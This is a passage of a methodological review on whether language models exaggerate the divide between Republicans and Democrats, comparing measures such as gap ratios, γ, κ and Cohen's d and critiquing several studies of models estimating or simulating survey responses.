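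Large values of γ need particular care. With real means of 5 and 3, a γ of 1 puts the higher group at 7, the end of the scale. Two of Jeoung and colleagues' models had an average γ above 1, which must come partly from questions where the parties are closer together.

To avoid dividing by small gaps, Bordalo and colleagues fitted the believed means to the real means of both groups across all questions at once. Their data covered 111 comparisons, 45 from a morality questionnaire and 66 from election surveys, and people exaggerated the difference between the groups in 109 of them. The formula predicts a coefficient of 1 + γ for a group's own mean and −γ for the other group's. For beliefs about conservatives in the election surveys, the coefficients were 0.98 and −0.86. Both have the predicted sign, but the first implies a γ of about zero and the second a γ of 0.86, so the formula predicts the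 direction of people's errors better than their size.

One reason may be that γ uses only averages, while the theory is about whole distributions. The theory predicts larger errors when a group's most distinctive answer is far from its most common one. Conservatives' most distinctive answer is also their most common one on whether it can ever be right to kill someone, and people misplaced the average conservative on that question by 0.09 points on a six-point scale. The error was 1.06 points on the moral relevance of caring for someone weak, where the two answers differ.

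Jeoung and colleagues also use a measure that takes distinctive answers into account:

believed mean = real mean + ε × (*R* − 1).

Here *R* is how many times more common the higher group's two most distinctive answers are in that group than in the other. The formula for the lower group has a minus sign instead of the plus. When the groups are alike, *R* is close to 1, so ε is as unstable as γ.

The theory also implies that beliefs about a group depend on which group it is compared with. Bordalo and colleagues tested this with pictures of 25 girls, 13 in purple shirts and 12 in green, next to 25 boys. When the boys wore the same colors, 35 percent of participants picked the rarer color as the most common. When the boys' green shirts were replaced with blue ones, so that only girls wore green, 46 percent did. A model might likewise describe Republicans differently when the prompt also mentions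 Democrats.

### Differences within a party

In the table's last row, the party means are exactly right, but each member is only half as far from the party's average as in reality. About 25 percent of Democrats are on the conservative side of the midpoint in the real answers, compared with 9 percent in the model's. This model would
 correctly describe the average Democrat, but if asked to play a hundred Democrats, it would produce far too few conservative ones.

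Two measures detect this error because they compare the gap between the parties with the spread of answers within them. Cohen's d is the difference between the parties' means divided by the standard deviation within the parties. In the example, it is 2 ÷ 1.5 = 1.3 for the real answers and 2 ÷ 0.75 = 2.7 for the model.

The share of variation explained by party, which statisticians write as η² (eta squared), is

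variance between parties ÷ (variance between parties + variance within parties).

Each party's mean is 1 point from the overall mean of 4, so the variance between parties is 1. The variance within them is 1.5², or 2.25, so party explains 1 ÷ 3.25, or 31 percent, of the real variation. For the model, the variance within parties is only about 0.56, so the share rises to 64 percent. Chen and colleagues subtract the human share from the model's, so a positive result means the model overstates how much of the variation group membership explains.

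Both measures can miss an exaggerated gap. If a model put the parties at 5.4 and 2.6 with a standard deviation of 2.1, the gap ratio would be 1.4, but Cohen's d would still be 1.3 and the explained share still 31 percent. The explained share also depends on how many members of each party are in the sample. With one Republican for every nine Democrats, the same real answers would give 14 percent instead of 31, so the simulated sample needs the same mix as the survey. The explained share also uses squared differences, so it would not change if the model swapped the parties' positions.

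When answers have no natural order, averaging them is meaningless, so Chen and colleagues use Cramér's V. It ranges from 0 (group and answer are unrelated) to 1 (they are perfectly associated). It works for any set of categories, but it ignores their order, so on a 7-point scale it treats a move from 4 to 5 like a move from 1 to 7.

Researchers also have to separate how consistent a model's answers are from how much disagreement it attributes to a group. If they ask a model 20 times where the Democratic Party stands, the spread of the answers measures only consistency. In Jeoung and colleagues' tests, Llama 2, an open model from Meta, gave the same answer all 20 times on almost every election question, but this doesn't show that it treats all Democrats as identical.

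A high κ (kappa), the measure that Jeoung and colleagues use to compare ways of reducing stereotypes, can come from consistent answers rather than exaggeration. To calculate κ, they find the answer most distinctive of Republicans in the model's responses, divide its frequency for Republicans by its frequency for Democrats, and then divide the result by the real share of Republicans who give that answer. They add one to every count to avoid dividing by zero. If a model answers 5 for Republicans and 4 for Democrats all 20 times, the frequency ratio is 21. The ratio is also 21 if the model answers 7 and 1 every time.

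### Distances without a direction

Many studies score a model by how far its distribution of answers is from the real one. The Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance, is how far answers must move on average to turn one distribution into the other. It is 0.6 for all three models in the table. One model moved every Republican's answer up by 0.6, another moved them down by 0.6, and the third moved them toward the party's average by a mean of about 0.6. A lower distance is always better, but a high distance doesn't show whether the model exaggerated.

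Other common scores share this limitation. Total variation distance is the share of answers that would have to change, however far they move. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, express accuracy in people. A model is worth *r* respondents if its predictions are as accurate as a poll of *r* random people, where

*r* = variance of a single person's answer ÷ the model's mean squared error.

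This makes accuracy easy to picture, but squaring removes the direction of the error.

A model can also match the whole public well while making large errors about the parties. Suppose 60 percent of Republicans and 40 percent of Democrats support a policy. A model that estimates 90 and 10 percent still gets the national figure of 50 percent right, but its gap ratio is 4.

Distances are more useful when they compare groups with each other. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) measured the distances among six groups in a model's answers and divided them by the same distances in a survey. A ratio above 1 means the model's groups are too different, in their averages, their spread or both. The ratio would not reveal a model that had swapped two groups' answers. Chance differences between small samples also push the distances up, since a distance can't be negative.

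### What counts as the truth

All of these measures are valid only if the survey gives the right answer to the question the model was asked. Like Westfall and colleagues, Jeoung and colleagues compared answers about "the Democratic Party" with the views of its voters. If the party's leaders are further from the center than its voters, a model that accurately described the leaders would seem to exaggerate.

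For people, this confusion probably isn't the main cause of the error. Bordalo and colleagues' questionnaire about morality asked about a "typical liberal" and a "typical conservative," and people still exaggerated the difference by an average of 0.66 points on a six-point scale. The average was 0.59 points on a seven-point scale in the election surveys, which asked about parties. Models may be more sensitive to the wording, so a test should ask about people who consider themselves Democrats.

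Old survey data can also make an accurate model seem to exaggerate. Jeoung and colleagues took their real answers from a file that combines decades of election surveys, and Westfall and colleagues found that the real distance between the parties roughly doubled from 1970 to 2008. If the gap on an issue grew from 1 point to 2 and averaged 1.5 over the period, a model that described today's parties perfectly would have a gap ratio of 1.33. The human guesses in the file are just as old, so comparing the model with them doesn't solve the problem. Grief-Albert and colleagues used a single survey, but it dates from 2019, and their models were trained on text that runs to 2024 or 2025.

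Questions about percentages have another problem, because people misjudge small and large shares on almost any subject. YouGov found that Americans think 34 percent of adults are left-handed, when 10 to 12 percent are. Landy, Guay and Marghetis (2017), in *Bias and ignorance in demographic perception*, argue that people who are unsure of a number sensibly move their guess toward a typical value. Their model works with the logarithm of the odds, where the odds are a share divided by the rest:

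log odds of the guess = *w* × log odds of the real share + (1 − *w*) × log odds of a typical share.

The weight *w* measures how much people rely on what they know about the particular group. If *w* is 0.5 and the typical share is 50 percent, even someone with perfect information would report a true share of 4 percent as 17 percent and a true share of 85 percent as 70 percent.

Landy and colleagues applied this to a survey in which 11,527 people in 14 countries estimated figures such as the share of immigrants or Christians. The typical error fell from 17 percentage points to 6 once they allowed for the adjustment. For 43 of the 98 estimates, the remaining error was in the opposite direction to the original one. For example, people in every country overestimated the share of immigrants, but in most countries they did so by less than the model predicts for a group of that size.

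In *Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate the size of minority groups*, Guay, Marghetis and colleagues (2025) offer the same explanation for Americans' guesses about minorities. In *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, Kardosh and Sklar (2026) reply that this explanation is incomplete, because minorities also stand out in perception and memory. In their experiments, participants who saw sets of faces that were 45 percent Black estimated the share at more than 50 percent. Moving a guess toward a typical minority share can't produce that result, because a typical minority share is below 50 percent. Kardosh and Sklar think both processes probably contribute.

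Some of the perception gaps in More in Common's survey may therefore have little to do with politics. Democrats were almost exactly right about the two statements that 46 and 48 percent of Republicans accept, and guessed far too low on the one that 85 percent accept, as expected if people adjust their guesses toward 50 percent. But Republicans guessed that 38 percent of Democrats reject completely open borders, when 71 percent do, and an adjustment toward 50 percent can't take a guess past 50. Adjustment toward a much lower typical value could explain that guess, but it would also have made the Democrats' accurate guesses too low.

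A better test uses questions where the two explanations predict opposite errors. If 90 percent of Republicans hold a view that few Democrats share, someone who exaggerates the partisan divide should guess more than 90 percent, while someone who only adjusts toward the middle should guess less. The same questions would show whether a model exaggerates or only avoids extreme percentages.

Careless respondents distort the survey figures that a model is compared with, too. Westwood and colleagues argued in 2022 that surveys overstate Americans' support for political violence, partly because inattentive people answer at random and partly because the questions are vague. If 2 percent of people truly support violence and a tenth of respondents pick yes or no at random, the survey will show 6.8 percent support. A model that also estimated 6.8 percent would match the survey but overstate true support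 more than threefold. Random answers also shrink the measured gap between parties. If a tenth of each party answers at random on a 7-point scale, means of 5 and 3 become 4.9 and 3.1, and an accurate model will seem to exaggerate the gap slightly.

Finally, a model may have memorized published results. Bang and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 345 respondents on 21 questions from the General Social Survey, a widely cited American survey, but only 13 to 79 on six other survey programs. To test models on unfamiliar results, they collected 250 questions from polls conducted in October and November 2026, after all sixteen models had been trained. The models were worth 7 to 49 respondents on these questions, and their ranking was almost the same as on the older surveys. Memorization therefore doesn't explain why some models estimate better than others, but it could still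 hide an exaggeration on famous questions.

### A sound test

For a sound test, researchers would survey a few thousand Republicans and Democrats about their own views and their guesses about both parties' views, and would publish nothing until the models had answered the same questions. Some questions would divide the parties sharply and others hardly at all, because researchers couldn't detect invented divisions if every question were divisive. A few would cover nonpolitical topics, such as pet ownership, to show how far people and models shift their estimates toward 50% on any subject.

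The samples need to be large. With 100 respondents, a 60 percent share has a typical sampling error of about 5 percentage points, and the difference between two such groups has an error of about 7. A real gap of 5 points could not be reliably distinguished from sampling error. Where Bang and colleagues know the sample sizes, they subtract the expected sampling error from a model's score so that the poll's inaccuracy doesn't count against the model.

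The models would get the same question wording as the people, for both estimation and simulation. In estimation, they would give a percentage for every answer, since a single number for each party doesn't show how much its members differ. In simulation, the simulated respondents would have the same mix of parties as the survey. Researchers should also shuffle the answer options, because models can favor an option for its position in the list.

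Grief-Albert and colleagues avoid the list by letting simulated people answer freely and having a second model sort the replies into categories. Agreement between the model's sorting and an expert's was 0.66, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This method could itself add exaggeration if the second model classified vague replies from simulated Republicans as conservative.

The results should show the direction of each error. For each party, researchers can report how many points the model shifted the mean away from the other party, using a negative number for a shift toward it, along with the real and simulated standard deviations. They can calculate a single gap ratio from the totals over all questions instead of averaging the ratios for individual questions, which can be unstable.

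Comparing a model's estimates with human guesses, as well as with the real figures, shows whether relying on the model would make people's beliefs more accurate. For example, if the real gap is 2 points and people guess 3.8, a model that estimates 3 exaggerates, but a person who believed it would end up closer to the truth. If the model estimates 5, that person would end up further away. Another model's estimates are a poor substitute for human guesses. In Bang and colleagues' study, when the best model missed by more than 5 percentage points, the second-best erred in the same direction 93 percent of the time.

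## Tests that ask models what groups of people think

Jeoung and colleagues ran the closest test of false polarization in models. They took ten questions from the American National Election Study, on issues such as health insurance, defense spending and abortion, and asked six models where Democrats and Republicans stand. They compared the models' answers with where party members had placed themselves and where survey respondents had placed the parties. The models, all since replaced by newer ones, were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Google's Gemini Pro, Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

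On the health insurance question, 1 stands for a government plan and 7 for private insurance. The average Republican was at 4.9 and the average Democrat at 3.1. Survey respondents came close, with average guesses of 5.1 and 2.9. GPT-3.5's estimates were 6.9 and 2.3, a gap of 4.6 points compared with the real gap of 1.8.

The gap ratios for three of the models cover all ten questions and come from the averages that Jeoung and colleagues published for each question. The GPT-4 row uses a separate run of the same questions.

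| | Democrats | Republicans | Gap | Gap ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members' own answers | 3.2 | 4.3 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Survey respondents' guesses | 3.0 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Llama 2 | 2.7 | 4.8 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4 | 1.8 | 4.8 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.4 | 5.8 | 3.4 | 3.2 |

All three models exaggerated more than people did. GPT-4 placed Democrats 1.5 points too far left and Republicans 0.5 points too far right.

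Jeoung and colleagues summarize the errors with γ, which is positive when a belief is exaggerated. The average was 0.44 for people, 0.59 for Llama 3, 0.76 for Qwen2.5, 0.86 for Llama 2, 0.89 for GPT-4, and 1.66 for both GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro. γ varied widely between questions, with standard deviations from 0.71 to 2.19. The averages appear to cover only the errors about Republicans, since those errors reproduce most of the published values for single questions. If so, they leave out most of GPT-4's exaggeration.

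People's average of 0.44 comes almost entirely from the questions on women's rights and abortion, where the parties' members differed little. Without those two questions, people's average is about zero and Llama 2's falls to 0.14, but the averages for GPT-4 (0.83), Gemini Pro (1.37) and GPT-3.5 (1.56) stay high. Dividing by small gaps therefore doesn't fully explain these three models' exaggeration.

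The models' errors also fit the theory that people overweight a group's distinctive answers. On the scale from liberal to conservative, Republicans' most distinctive answer is also their most common one, and no model placed them more than 0.9 points too far right. On defense spending, their most distinctive answer is 6, while their most common is 4. On that question, GPT-3.5 placed them too far right by 2.0 points, Gemini Pro by 1.5 points, and GPT-4 by 1.4 points. This compares only two questions, though.

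Jeoung and colleagues repeated the test with 266 Republicans' and 450 Democrats' answers to a questionnaire about moral values such as loyalty, fairness and respect for authority. Five of the six models exaggerated less than they had on the election questions. Llama 2's γ was close to zero, and Llama 3's was −0.33, so on average Llama 3 placed Republicans closer to Democrats than their own answers did. Llama 3 was the smallest model in the test, and its γ varied so much between questions that little can be inferred about any one question from the average.

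### Other explanations for the gap

The models may have described the parties' leaders, while the benchmark is the parties' voters. Jeoung and colleagues' printed example asks about "the Democratic Party," and their list of prompts uses "Democrats" and "Republicans," but a model could take any of these terms to mean politicians. Results from the moral questionnaire offer some support for this explanation. Parties take official positions on health insurance but not on how much loyalty matters, so a model that described leaders should exaggerate less on the moral questions, and most of the models did.

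However, people exaggerated less than the models did when they answered the same ambiguous question. Some of the models' placements would also be too extreme for many politicians. For example, Llama 2 and Gemini Pro always answered that Republicans want the law never to permit abortion, although many Republican politicians accept exceptions.

The age of the survey data is a second problem. If the parties have since moved apart and the real gap is now 2.1 points, twice the average in the data, the gap ratio would be 1.0 for Llama 2, 1.4 for GPT-4 and 1.6 for GPT-3.5. Llama 2 would then show no exaggeration, and the other two models would show much less.

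These problems leave the size of the exaggeration very uncertain. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 probably still exaggerated on these questions, since their gaps are too wide even under a generous assumption about how far the parties have moved.

### Warning a model about stereotypes

People sometimes correct a stereotyped judgment when someone points it out. Jeoung and colleagues tried three ways of getting models to correct theirs. The first was to begin the prompt with an explanation of how stereotypes distort judgments. The second was to show the model its first answer with that explanation and ask for a revision, and the third was to ask the model to give reasons.

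The measure of stereotyping was κ, and a higher value is supposed to mean more of it. All three methods seemed to greatly reduce GPT-4's stereotyping. Its κ on the election questions fell from 115 to 27 with the warning, 33 with reasons and 25 with a revision. κ also fell sharply for GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 2. Qwen2.5's κ barely changed, and the warning raised Llama 3's from 11 to 17.

Much of this improvement is probably not real. κ depends on how many times researchers ask each question, because the calculation adds one to every count. If a model always gives one answer for Republicans and another for Democrats, the frequency ratio is 21 after twenty repetitions but only 6 after five, which is 3.5 times lower. On four of the ten questions, GPT-4's κ was exactly 3.5 times lower with the warning. On three others, the drop is what five repetitions would produce if GPT-4 had given its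 usual answer 18 or 19 times out of 20 without the warning. Jeoung and colleagues probably repeated the warning prompt only five times, and GPT-4 probably placed Republicans at the same position as before on seven of the ten questions.

Asking GPT-4 to revise its answer may have worked better than warning it. On the scale from liberal to conservative, the published values imply that GPT-4 moved its placement of Republicans from 6 to 5, close to their real average of 5.1. Yet κ was higher after the revision (24) than with the warning (16), because κ divides by the share of Republicans who choose a given position, and fewer choose 5 than 6. A useful test of these prompts would report how far the placements moved.

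### What models state and what they act out

In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) asked five models for the whole distribution of answers within groups, including Democrats and Republicans. Unlike a single placement, a distribution can show how much a party's members differ. They tested the models on 100 divisive questions from Pew surveys, 100 international questions, and 235 books that 346 people had rated by how likely they were to read them.

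The researchers obtained each distribution from the models in three ways. They had a model state a percentage for every answer, had it write 30 answers as if 30 members of the group had replied, and read off the probability it gave to each answer option as its next word. The score is the share of answers that would have to change to match the real distribution.

The models were most accurate when they stated percentages. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus was off by 23 percent this way and by 33 percent when it wrote out 30 answers. GPT-4 was off by 23 and 28 percent, respectively. Some of this difference is chance, since even 30 random draws from the real distribution would be off by 12 percent on average. Their next-word probabilities were the least accurate. GPT-4's were off by 55 percent, while a guess that every answer is equally common would have been off by only 36 percent.

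An experiment with a biased coin shows that a lack of knowledge can't fully explain this. Meister and colleagues told models the probability of heads and asked them to simulate a flip. The models could state the probability and write 30 flips in roughly the right proportion, but their next-word probabilities for a single flip were far off.

The models' book ratings reflected a stereotype of Democrats as eager readers. When told to answer as Democrats, the models on average gave "very likely to read" 25 percent of the time and "very unlikely" 13 percent of the time. Real Democrats gave those answers 12 percent and 33 percent of the time. Including real results from five similar questions in the prompt greatly reduced this error. Meister and colleagues describe the simulated people as more polarized than real ones, but the study's scores measure how far the models' answers were from real answers,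 which doesn't show whether the models put the parties too far apart.

*Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) compared stated percentages with next-word probabilities in six somewhat newer models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It also used the World Values Survey, which covers 66 countries and regions. On average across three of the models, the answer a model gave the highest percentage differed from the answer the model itself was most likely to give on 37 percent of the survey's questions.

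The two methods also produced opposite errors in how varied the answers were. Liu and colleagues measured how evenly answers are spread on a scale from 0 (everyone agrees) to 1 (all answers are equally common). Real groups scored 0.75, stated percentages 0.85 and next-word probabilities 0.32. When models state percentages, they therefore tend to overstate how much a group's members differ, while people tend to understate it. In *BehaviorBench*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that general-purpose models' predictions of how people play economic games and answer personality questions varied too little. They built each distribution from predictions about individuals, which is closer to acting out answers than to stating percentages.

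These errors in variety could lead the same model to understate the gap between parties when it estimates percentages and greatly exaggerate it when it simulates party members. Suppose that 70 percent of Republicans and 40 percent of Democrats support a policy. A model that spreads its percentages too evenly might estimate 60 and 45, for a gap ratio of 0.5. If that model always gives its most likely answer when it speaks as a party member, all the simulated Republicans will support the policy and all the simulated Democrats will oppose it, for a gap ratio of 3.3.

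A model can also score well without much knowledge by spreading its answers evenly across the options. Liu and colleagues found that one model's stated answers matched Mongolia second best of all the countries and regions, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers are spread unusually evenly, so a model that spreads its own answers evenly comes close to them. A similar effect could make a model look accurate about a divided party.

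Liu and colleagues combined the two distributions using a weight fitted to each model and set of questions. The mixture agreed with the model's own most likely answer 96 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the stated percentages, and its spread nearly matched that of real groups. But the mixture had an overall error of 34 percent, compared with 29 percent for the stated percentages, so a researcher who only wants to know what Republicans think would do better with the stated percentages.

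### How accurate current models are

Bang and colleagues asked sixteen much newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, what percentage of people chose each answer to 961 questions from seven survey programs. On average, the models' estimates were as accurate as polls of 6 to 23 random people. Assuming that every answer is equally common was as accurate as a poll of 4 people.

Bang and colleagues tested how well models estimate groups' answers to 246 questions from weekly American polls in October and November 2026. The polls report results for twenty groups, defined by party, ideology, 2024 vote, age, race and other traits. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, was as accurate as a poll of 27 members of a group. On a question that splits a group 60 to 40, a poll of that size is typically off by about 9 percentage points.

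Assuming that every group thinks like the whole public was as accurate as surveying 15 members of a group. Five of the eleven OpenAI and Anthropic models did worse than that assumption, but all eleven beat it when Bang and colleagues put the real result for the whole public in the prompt. Claude Fable 5.2 rose from the equivalent of surveying 27 members to 163, which corresponds to a typical error of about 4 points.

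The improvement is so large because a model tends to make similar errors about a group and about the public. If it overstates support for a policy by 8 points among Republicans, it often overstates support among all Americans by a similar amount, so the difference between its two estimates can be accurate even when both are wrong. Bang and colleagues added this difference to the real result for the public, without showing the model that result. This alone raised Claude Fable 5.2's worth to 116.

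None of these newer studies reports whether models' estimates put Republicans and Democrats too far apart or too close together. Bang and colleagues' figures come from squared errors, so they don't show the direction of the errors, but they do limit how large an exaggeration could be.

The limit comes from 113 questions in new polls that reported results for Democrats, Republicans and Independents. Using the whole public's result as the estimate for each party was as accurate as polling 11 party members. The error of that method is the true difference between the party and the public. Adding Claude Fable 5.2's estimate of that difference made the method as accurate as polling 99 members, with a squared error one-ninth as large.

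Suppose that a model makes every difference between a party and the public *g* times its true size. Its error is then *g* − 1 times the true difference, and

(*g* − 1)² = 11 ÷ 99 = 1/9.

So *g* would be either 1.33 or 0.67. If the model also makes other errors, exaggeration accounts for less of the total, and *g* has to be closer to 1. Since *g* works much like a gap ratio, Claude Fable 5.2's average exaggeration on these questions can't be much more than a third. The table shows the same calculation for other models.

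| Model | Worth with the model's difference added | Possible range of *g* |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99 | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 73 | 0.6 to 1.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66 | 0.6 to 1.4 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 41 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 17 | 0.2 to 1.8 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 6 | up to 2.4 |

This means the strongest models don't exaggerate nearly as much as GPT-4 did in Jeoung and colleagues' test, where its gap ratio was 2.8. A model that exaggerated that much would be worth only about 3 party members in this table, less than the weakest of the sixteen. The small open models could still exaggerate a lot. For OLMo 3 7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, adding the model's party difference gave a worse result than ignoring party.

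Progress in AI is only one possible reason for the contrast with GPT-4. Bang and colleagues asked for percentages of Democrats and Republicans in recent polls, while Jeoung and colleagues asked for one position per party and used older data. The limit is also an average that gives the most weight to the most divisive questions, so a model could still report divisions on questions where the parties agree. It applies to models that estimate the parties and the public together. When Claude Fable 5.2 estimated them in separate requests, the worth of its differences fell from 99 to 65.

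Some errors about the whole public have a clear direction. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) used model predictions that researchers had collected almost daily during the 2024 presidential campaign. All nine model versions with usable answers overestimated how many voters viewed Kamala Harris favorably. Their median prediction was about 60 percent, 10 to 15 points above the polls, and GPT-4o predicted more than 80 percent. Errors about Donald Trump were smaller and went in both directions. Internet access did not reliably make the predictions more accurate. The study did not examine the parties separately, so the models could have overestimated Harris's popularity among Democrats, among Republicans or among everyone.

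### Are models better guessers than people?

Models can do better or worse than people, depending partly on whether they are compared with one person or with the average of many. Jeoung and colleagues compared models with the average of thousands of guesses, and the models did worse. Meister and colleagues collected four guesses per question from online workers and scored them the same way as the models' guesses. On the Pew questions and the books, the workers were off by 25 percent, GPT-4 by 20 percent and Claude 3 Opus by 22 percent. GPT-3.5 did slightly worse than the workers.

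Meister and colleagues were not impressed by this, because people are known to judge their opponents' opinions poorly. But a modest improvement is still useful to someone who would otherwise rely on their own guess.

The health insurance question shows how both results can be true. The average guess about Republicans was off by only 0.2 points, but individual guesses varied so much that a typical respondent was off by about 1.6 points. GPT-4 put Republicans at 6, an error of 1.1 points, which made it less accurate than the average guess but more accurate than a typical respondent.

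Models also do well on subjects that have little to do with party. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) found that models made smaller errors than nearly every participant on the same scenarios. Judging a norm that most people share is easier than judging how two parties differ, so this result provides little evidence about false polarization.

A model may also be able to predict people's mistaken beliefs about each other. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) tests whether models can predict what people around the world think others believe. This ability would be useful for correcting perception gaps if a model could separately estimate what Republicans believe and what Democrats think Republicans believe.

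A model that is more accurate than a typical person could still make the public's average estimate less accurate. People err in different directions, so many of their errors cancel out in the average. A model gives nearly the same answer to everyone who asks, so people who rely on it would tend to err in the same direction.

Asking several models doesn't solve this problem, because they share most of their errors. Bang and colleagues found that all sixteen models together were as informative as 25 respondents, barely more than the best model alone. The squared distance between the two strongest models was just over a third of their squared distance from the real results, so they usually err in the same direction.

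The direction of these shared errors determines whether they distort the picture of polarization. Zerhoudi's *Wrong Together* (2026), which Bang and colleagues cite, found that shared errors cancel when they affect two groups equally. If every model overstates support for a policy by 8 points in both parties, the gap between the parties is still correct. If every model overstates support by 8 points among Democrats and understates it by 8 among Republicans, the gap is off by 16 points, and the models' agreement makes it look reliable.

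## Tests that ask models to answer as members of a group

Simulation became popular because the first results were good. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 short first-person descriptions of thousands of participants in American surveys and called the output "silicon samples." GPT-3's simulated votes in the 2012, 2016 and 2020 presidential elections correlated with the participants' real votes at 0.90 to 0.94, but among people who leaned toward neither party, the correlation fell to 0.02 in 2020. In another test, GPT-3 used eleven of a participant's survey answers to predict a twelfth. The strength of the links between answers, measured by Cramér's V, differed from the real data by only 0.026 on average. However, voting is a poor test of exaggeration because strong partisans nearly always vote for their party, so a model that made all of them do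 so would be almost exactly right.

A later test on the same election survey was less encouraging. In 2023, ChatGPT answered as 7,530 of the survey's participants and rated their feelings toward groups such as liberals and Christians from 0 to 100. The averages for the whole sample were close to the real ones, but the ratings varied too little, and within each party they were often 10 to 20 points too extreme. A researcher who used these ratings to plan a study would have concluded that 33 partisans were enough to detect a change in polarization since 2012, but based on the real answers, the study would have needed almost ten times as many.

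### Simulated people against a lookup table

Chen and colleagues tested whether a simulated person is more informative than a table of how similar people usually answer. They used two models from Anthropic, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and two from Meta, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model received a real person's demographic profile and predicted that person's answer to a survey question, either by choosing one option or by giving a probability for each. Ten questions came from the General Social Survey, whose profiles include party and political views, and 16 came from the World Values Survey, with respondents from 63 countries. The models simulated about 100 people per question.

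The lookup table gives the most common answer among respondents outside the test who have the same demographics. It predicted 59 percent of the Americans' answers correctly, and no language model did better. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, reached 62 percent. On the World Values Survey, the table was right 39 percent of the time, while the language models were right only 17 to 25 percent when they chose a single answer. The models did much better at reproducing the overall distribution of answers, especially when they gave probabilities.

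Demographics were also much more strongly related to opinions in the models' answers than they are among real people. Political views explain about 1.5 percent of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but they explained up to about 67 percent in the models' answers. Among real Americans, the share with "a great deal" of confidence ranges only from 13 to 24 percent across seven political categories, from extremely liberal to extremely conservative. On whether it is better for men to work and women to take care of the home, political views explain about 10 percent of the variation among real people and 60 to 69 percent in the models' answers.

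These are the most dramatic examples. Across all the combinations of American questions and demographic groups that Chen and colleagues analyzed this way, the models' median excess was 3 to 10 percentage points, depending on the model and the prompt. Some of that is chance, because the models' figures come from about 100 simulated people per question and the human figures from thousands of real ones. Even if answers had nothing to do with politics, dividing 100 people into seven groups would explain, on average,

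(7 − 1) ÷ (100 − 1) = 6 percent

of the variation. The typical excess is therefore weak evidence of exaggeration, but chance can't explain a jump from 1.5 to 67 percent.

The American figures also cover only the three questions whose answers have a natural order, which are about happiness, gender roles and banks. Cramér's V also works for the other questions, such as those on abortion and gun permits. By that measure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly exaggerated in 22 of 40 combinations of question and group.

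More capable models did not exaggerate less. Claude Sonnet 4.6 exaggerated more than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and Llama 3.3 70B exaggerated more than Llama 3.1 8B in most comparisons. The answers also depended on details that should not matter. When Chen and colleagues reversed the order of the options, about 10 percent of the two Claude models' answers to the American questions changed, compared with 1 to 3 percent when they repeated the prompt unchanged.

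### Choosing the wrong group

A company or political campaign might use simulated people to decide which part of the public to target. To test how much this could mislead them, Chen and colleagues compared simulated responses with real data on which group scored highest and how large the gap was between the highest- and lowest-scoring groups.

The models typically inflated the gap two- to fourfold. Their median gaps were 1.3 to 4.1 times the real ones on the American questions and 2.0 to 4.7 times on the World Values Survey. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose single answers, it put the wrong group first in 50 percent of the American cases and 72 percent of the international ones. It also produced a "spurious" split, a large gap where the real groups barely differ, in 28 percent of the international cases, and two other models did so in up to 41 percent of cases. For example, people with different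 levels of education differ by less than 5 points on whether the government should take more responsibility for providing for everyone, but the simulated groups differed by 74 points.

Small samples are a bigger problem here. Suppose that 20 percent of every political category has a great deal of confidence in banks, and that a survey includes 14 people from each of the seven categories. By chance alone, the highest and lowest categories would typically differ by almost 30 points. A survey of 100 real people would therefore also show divisions that don't exist and often rank the wrong group first. To separate the models' errors from sampling error, researchers would need to compare the simulations with equally small samples of real people.

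### Opinions that fit together too well

Bang, Kim and Min (2026) made that kind of comparison in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*. They used three American surveys: one on five policy areas, including climate, taxes and veterans' care; the 2024 General Social Survey; and one on federal spending. The models were Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, Google's Gemma 4 26B and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol. Each persona prompt gave a real respondent's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology.

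Each number in the table is the simulated result divided by the real one, so an accurate simulation would score 1 in every column. The first row compares two samples of real people and shows how far the numbers can differ from 1 by chance.

| | Gap between parties | Standard deviation within parties | Variation explained by party | Correlation between unrelated issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two human samples | 1.0–1.1 | 1.00–1.04 | 1.0–1.2 | 1.0–1.1 |
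| Qwen3.8-27B, policy survey | 1.8 | 0.91 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, General Social Survey | 1.4 | 0.83 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, spending survey | 1.6 | 0.87 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| Gemma 4 26B, policy survey | 1.8 | 0.56 | 4.3 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 4 26B, General Social Survey | 1.6 | 0.63 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Gemma 4 26B, spending survey | 1.8 | 0.62 | 3.7 | 2.0 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol, policy survey | 2.2 | 0.41 | 7.6 | 4.6 |

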